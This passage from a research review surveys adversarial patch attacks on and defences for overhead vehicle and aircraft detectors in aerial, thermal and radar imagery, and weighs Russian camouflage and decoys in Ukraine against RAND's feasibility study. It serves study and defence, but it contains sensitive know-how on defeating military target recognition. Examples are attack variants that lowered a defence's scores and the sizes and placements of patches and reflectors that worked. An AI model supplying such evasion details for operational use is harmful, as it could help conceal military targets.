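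ARMOR also failed on some cars, despite the average score of 0.62. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues then varied the attack in five ways. Starting from random pixels instead of the transfer patch lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48, and targeting the mean score instead of the highest lowered it to 0.52. The researchers did not combine these two changes, so a stronger attack may well exist.

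The printed tests used only transfer patches, so they don't show how well ARMOR would resist a printed defence-aware patch. ARMOR's detection confidence also fell considerably on fast-moving toy cars without patches, possibly because motion blur changes the features it relies on. Satellite images could cause a similar drop, because ARMOR trains the detector to rely less on the surrounding ground, which matters most for detecting very small cars.

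### Random patches in thermal images

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to detecting people in thermal images. Its method, POD, pastes random squares into the training images. Some are black, some invert the brightness of the image beneath them, and some contain noise. The detector also learns to detect patches as a second kind of object.

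POD raised average precision (AP) on clean images from 92.0% to 93.6%. Against the warm and cold pads of the HOTCOLD attack, it raised AP from 36.2% to 76.4%. Against insulating patches with optimised shapes, on a different set of images, it raised AP from 50.1% to 91.3%. Training took no longer than usual. A version that computed new attacks during training took five times as long and performed about as well. Teaching the detector to report patches also helped, as AP against the pads was 65.8% without it.

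This defence is designed for detection, but it was tested on edited images of people, who were at least 120 pixels tall in the main collection. Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patches are less effective than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for the attacks they tested, but they describe no attack designed to defeat POD. They also did not test vehicles, whose heat patterns change much more than people's with the weather and time of day.

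### Radar defences mostly protect classifiers

Peng and colleagues used their simulated scatterers for adversarial training as well as for attacks. To save time, they tried only one candidate per image, for 20 rounds. The table gives AConvNet's percentage accuracy in classifying MSTAR vehicles.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on scatterers | Training on pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
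| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel noise | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers reduces clean accuracy only slightly and makes the network much more resistant to scatterer attacks, although three scatterers still make it wrong more often than right. Each kind of training protects only against its own kind of attack, and training on scatterers makes the network more vulnerable to pixel noise. That trade-off is reasonable for a defender who expects reflectors on the ground, because an attacker needs access to the image file to add pixel noise.

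Other methods reject suspicious images instead of trying to name the vehicle correctly. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) treats attacked images as unlikely compared with clean ones. In its usual form, the energy of an image x depends on the scores sₖ that the network gives to the possible names:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(sₖ)

Class scores of 10, 6 and 5 give the first class a confidence of 98%, as do scores of 5, 1 and 0, but the energies are about −10 and −5 respectively. Energy can therefore reveal an unusual image even when the network's confidence is high. The paper reports that this works better than earlier methods when the attack changes only the area around the vehicle. Further training widens the energy gap between clean and attacked images.

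The Bayesian classifier by Ye and colleagues runs slightly different copies of a network and flags an image when they are too uncertain. It caught over 80% of attacked images, with false alarms on fewer than 20% of clean ones. That could be too many false alarms in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 images contain an attack, a system that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of clean images would raise 8 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. However, the method shows a human reviewer where the added scatterers probably are, which should speed up checking each flagged image.

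Neither method searches a scene for vehicles. Chen and Chu mention a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues that trained a SAR detector to find vehicles near corner reflectors. The detector reached an mAP of 56%. The review gives no score for the detector without this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

### Several networks, or a cleaner image

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks in the hope that one patch will not fool them all. Chen and Chu describe two such defences for drones, at least one of which needs no retraining. They also cite doubts about whether an ensemble is much more robust than the individual networks in it. Limited computing power also makes it hard to run several networks on a small aircraft.

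Mei and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that the benefit of combining detectors depends on the attack. The best sheet they placed beneath the model aircraft worked against all the other detectors, so averaging the detectors' outputs would not have helped. When the patches were on the aircraft, a second detector would probably have found many of the aircraft.

A cleaning network is designed to repair the whole image before detection. *DisPatch* (2025) redraws the image with a diffusion model and replaces the areas that look adversarial. It protected person detectors better than rival defences did, but the diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. A model with that training might redraw a 15-pixel car in an aerial image as road.

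In *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024) developed a network that removes synthetic clouds an attacker has added to an overhead image file. The network protects salient object detection, which marks conspicuous pixels, so the result doesn't show that it would help a detector find aircraft hidden by a printed patch.

### Guarantees with conditions

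A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed against a particular object or image. ObjectSeeker, for example, covers large parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on what remains. If an adversarial patch is small enough, at least one of these partly covered images shows part of the object without the patch. If the detector can recognise the object from that part alone, no pattern on the patch can hide it.

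In tests by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP for people from 32.2% to 69.2% against one patch. NutNet reached 87.4%, though it offers no guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, which is a problem in a car park where several vehicles may carry them. A panel in the middle of a distant car's roof may also leave too few visible pixels for the detector to recognise the car.

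Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) present HiCert in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. For a certified image, HiCert guarantees to detect every harmful patched version within the limits, but not to classify it correctly. Earlier methods could not certify images that the network already misclassified, or whose partly masked copies received different labels. HiCert can certify some of these, but it protects classifiers rather than object detectors. Chen and Chu consider certification too slow for use in flight and suggest running it on the ground afterwards.

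### Looking again

Overhead sensors often image the same place more than once, so a defender can run further checks. Researchers have mostly proposed these checks rather than tested them against optimised attacks. Chen and Chu, for instance, suggest collecting attack and defence data from several angles in future work.

Viewing a target from a second angle could help considerably against radar attacks. In simulations by Cui and colleagues, an altered T-72 tank fooled classifiers in 84.2% of views from one range of directions and 48.0% from another. If the results were independent, the tank would fool classifiers from both directions only about 40% of the time. They may well not be independent, since the attack has to work from many directions, and a printed roof sheet looks much the same on every pass.

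A program that tracks cars through video could flag one that vanishes from the detector's output without driving away, as may happen when a driver parks between printed strips. Attackers have already begun to prepare for video, since the Harbin camouflage is designed to have a consistent effect from frame to frame.

Human review is the oldest of these checks. Chen and Chu recommend it but warn that it slows the system down. They tested a second check by an operator in the war-game simulation, which used no images, so the test does not show how often an analyst would notice a patched vehicle or how many false alarms the analyst could handle in a day.

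## Has this been done outside experiments?

Russian forces in the war in Ukraine have laid tyres on bombers, painted false aircraft on concrete and floated radar reflectors beside bridges. Some of these measures may well confuse a detector, but none is confirmed to use a pattern optimised against a neural network.

### Camouflage, decoys, jamming and optimised patterns

Ordinary camouflage, such as nets, tarpaulins and matching paint, makes an object harder for both people and software to recognise, and so does smoke. Russia used smoke generators in August 2023 to protect its bridge to occupied Crimea, according to the British defence ministry, as reported in Forces News' *Russia deploys smoke and underwater barriers to protect Kerch Bridge* (2023).

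A decoy is a false object, such as an inflatable aircraft, that draws attention or fire away from a real one. Jamming uses radio signals to interfere with a sensor or its communications. Radio interference can be easy to spot. Janes, a defence publisher, shows a processed satellite radar image in which interference reveals the sites of Swedish coastal radars.

An adversarial attack in the strict sense also requires someone to use a network's outputs or parameters to choose the design. A corner reflector that a soldier places beside a truck by eye is a decoy. It would look the same in a photograph if a program had chosen its position to lower a detector's score, but it would then be an adversarial attack.

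### Would an opponent bother?

RAND, a US research organisation, studied this question for the US Department of Defense. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

They imagined an enemy trying to hide one valuable object from a system that searches colour images, radar images and intercepted communications, with people checking whatever the software flags. They assumed the enemy could not edit the files, because an intruder with that much access could do more serious damage. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes conventional cyber attacks on an AI system as often more practical than adversarial ones for an attacker who already has access.

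The RAND team first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They used a classifier for small everyday pictures and let the attacker change every pixel.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

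An attacker who knew almost nothing did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that such attacks are difficult because they require a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that any substitute network resembles the target. In the tests on model aircraft, by contrast, success depended heavily on the choice of substitute.

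The study also covers the desert flights over a Jeep. The patches had no effect once the drone was above about 30 m. Near that height, example frames show the detector marking the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which would hardly hide it from an operator. Hartnett and colleagues' paper on what appear to be the same flights reports no frame in which a patch worked, so the two accounts may define success differently.

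The team concludes from these flights that an attacker facing a distant aircraft would need a pattern at least the size of a football field. That is plausible for their own design, which would be 48 m wide at its original scale, but a pattern designed for fewer pixels could be smaller. They also say that a moving vehicle could not feasibly carry a patch on its roof. That looks too strong given Long and colleagues' 2025 tests, in which boards 1.2 m wide reportedly worked on cars up to about 90 m from a drone, although that distance is still very close for a military aircraft.

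They also argue that even a patch that works in 99% of video frames would let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, the time it takes to record 100 frames. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch with the same success rate could work for 33 seconds and then fail for a third of a second.

Brief detections help only if the software keeps a record of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. The researchers recommend that a system with several sensors keep tracking an object even when its label changes, instead of relying on a simple majority vote.

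### Reflectors and a retrained detector

For the radar test, the team pasted MSTAR vehicles into larger radar scenes and trained a RetinaNet detector to find and classify them. They then added the calculated echo of a corner reflector about 30 cm wide to the middle of each vehicle. The detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect.

After retraining, the detector scored 56% on vehicles with reflectors. The team therefore considers reflectors a poor way to hide something, especially because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera.

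This is useful evidence because it concerns a detector. But mAP also falls when the detector finds a vehicle but misclassifies it, so the drop doesn't show how many vehicles the detector missed. The 56% applies only to a reflector in the middle of the vehicle, and an attacker could place it elsewhere. The team also calculated the echo for a shorter wavelength than the MSTAR radar uses, which overstates the reflector's strength by a factor of roughly 1.5.

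The main result does not strictly concern an adversarial attack, because placing a reflector in the middle of every vehicle involves no optimisation. The team did optimise the positions of three reflectors on a few images by trying every possible location. The reflectors did the most harm when they were close together near a single vehicle.

### Are simpler methods better?

Zhang and colleagues argue that other methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. A transmitter that can insert false signals into a radar image could deceive people as well as software, so its owner would have no reason to use a pattern that deceives only the software. This argument is persuasive, although they point out that the transmitter would have to track the radar very accurately.

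Their only direct comparison between adversarial and simpler methods used recorded speech. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 56% with added static and 32% with a lower sampling rate, but only to 70% with an adversarial recording. However, they had designed that recording to fool a program that transcribes speech. They did not film the Jeep under a tarpaulin or camouflage net, which would have been a much better test of the argument for overhead images.

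Chen and Chu consider the threat serious. They cite Du and colleagues' tests with filmed cars as evidence that physical attacks often succeed, and they warn that a detection error can lead to bad decisions later in a mission. They also argue that aircraft have limited computing power and therefore use smaller networks, which are easier to attack. It is doubtful that smaller networks are easier to attack, since larger versions of YOLOv5 were not reliably harder to fool in the tests by Dai and by Liu and colleagues.

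Those cars were only 40 to 60 m from the camera. RAND's scepticism is therefore convincing for distant aircraft and satellites, but less so for small drones.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show two Tu-95 bombers with car tyres on top at Engels, an air base deep inside Russia. *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a CNN report by Cotovio and Mezzofiore, quotes a NATO official who believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones but did not know if they would work. Other experts suggested the tyres might stop shrapnel or make the aircraft less visible to thermal cameras.

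The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* offered another explanation. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which in the last part of their flight compare an infrared image of the target with stored images. Tyres on a bomber might keep those images from matching.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion that tyres were a classic example of how covering an aircraft's wings can make it hard for computer-vision models to recognise it from above (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as official confirmation of its theory, but in that passage Moore did not mention Russia or missiles and gave no test results.

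The explanation may still be right. A car tyre is about 65 cm wide, so it covers about two pixels in each direction in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. Rows of tyres change the appearance of a Tu-95's wings but leave the outline of the aircraft, which has a 50 m wingspan, largely intact. A missile seeker gets much closer and could record the tyres in more detail. There is no public evidence that anyone used a neural network to choose where to put the tyres, so they are best described as improvised camouflage.

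Moore used the example to argue that soldiers should be able to label new images and retrain a model themselves. She said that if an update takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Zhang and colleagues describe a much faster cycle, in which developers need days or weeks to prepare a countermeasure and hours to install it. Central Command planned to have five groups of users test tools for labelling and retraining the following month.

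### Painted aircraft and shortened ships

In March 2024, British defence intelligence reported painted outlines of aircraft at nine Russian air bases, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024). Russian forces had also painted outlines of ships on quays, probably to confuse Ukrainian drone operators. The British analysts thought these measures were unlikely to significantly reduce Russian losses.

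According to another British report, described by Bashynskyi in *British intelligence*, images of fighters were painted on the ground at 12 or more bases. At Kirovske in Crimea, helicopters regularly landed on them, which spoiled the deception.

Painted outlines of aircraft are decoys for colour cameras, although they cast no shadow. RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* quotes Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the British think tank, who thinks the likely targets are attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise aircraft shapes. If he is right, the aim is to make software report an aircraft that isn't there, as in a false-alarm attack. But a painter needs only a picture of a bomber to copy, not access to the drone's network. Neither Bronk's comment nor the British reports include a test on a detector.

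According to the same British assessment, the Black Sea Fleet painted the bows and sterns of its ships black, probably to make the ships look smaller. In The War Zone's view, the paint also suppresses infrared radiation and breaks up the outline that a Storm Shadow seeker would try to match. Both explanations describe camouflage, the first against colour cameras and the second against thermal imagers.

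Forces News also reports that Russia put tyres on the wings of dummy aircraft. If that is correct, at least some of the tyres were probably there to deceive people. Tyres that stop software from recognising an aircraft would make a decoy less useful against that software, but they could make it look more like the real bombers to an analyst who had seen the earlier photographs.

### A bridge that appeared only on radar

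Sutton reports in *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea* that Russia towed two barges covered in radar reflectors to the Crimean Bridge around 29 June 2022. In *OSINT*, Sutton reports that the barges were still in satellite images on 5 September but had gone by 10 September. The British defence ministry instead says that Russia tried radar decoys on barges for several days in September, to deter radar-seeking missiles.

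The purpose of the barges is unclear. Sutton points out that the Ukrainian rockets then threatening other bridges did not use radar to find their targets.

Russia also placed reflectors in the river beside two damaged bridges near Kherson. A British update from August 2022, reproduced by Kyiv Post (2022), says they were probably there to hide a bridge from SAR imagery. There is evidence that they affected a real sensor. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reports that satellite radar data showed what looked like a new pontoon bridge, while optical satellite images showed none.

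The reflectors created a convincing false object in a radar image, which no published adversarial attack on radar has done with real equipment. But the evidence is about how people interpreted the image, not about a detector's output, and a row of reflectors can look like a bridge without any optimisation. A second sensor revealed the deception within days.

### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

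Automatic target recognition gives armies more reason to try optimised patterns. By 2024, The War Zone was reporting that AI-driven targeting had begun to appear in Ukraine and would probably spread to cheap weapons. The public cases are a poor guide to how often anyone has tried such a pattern, because they are those people noticed in photographs.

A successful hiding attack leaves nothing in the detector's output to investigate. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, even though they consider the risk low. A defender would have to learn about the missed vehicle from another source and then rule out an ordinary error. If a detector normally finds 80% of trucks, one missed truck with a strange panel on its roof is weak evidence of an attack. Three such misses in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time if the misses were independent, but trucks parked under the same trees could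 all be missed for the same reason.

Photographs would rarely show whether anyone has used such an attack outside experiments. In a satellite image, a roof panel covers too few pixels for an analyst to tell an optimised pattern from an ordinary painted sheet. The attacker would also have reason to keep the attack secret, since they would lose the advantage once the defender retrained the detector, and the defender would not want to reveal a weakness.

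The best evidence would be a captured panel that investigators could test on the detector, or the computer files used to design it.
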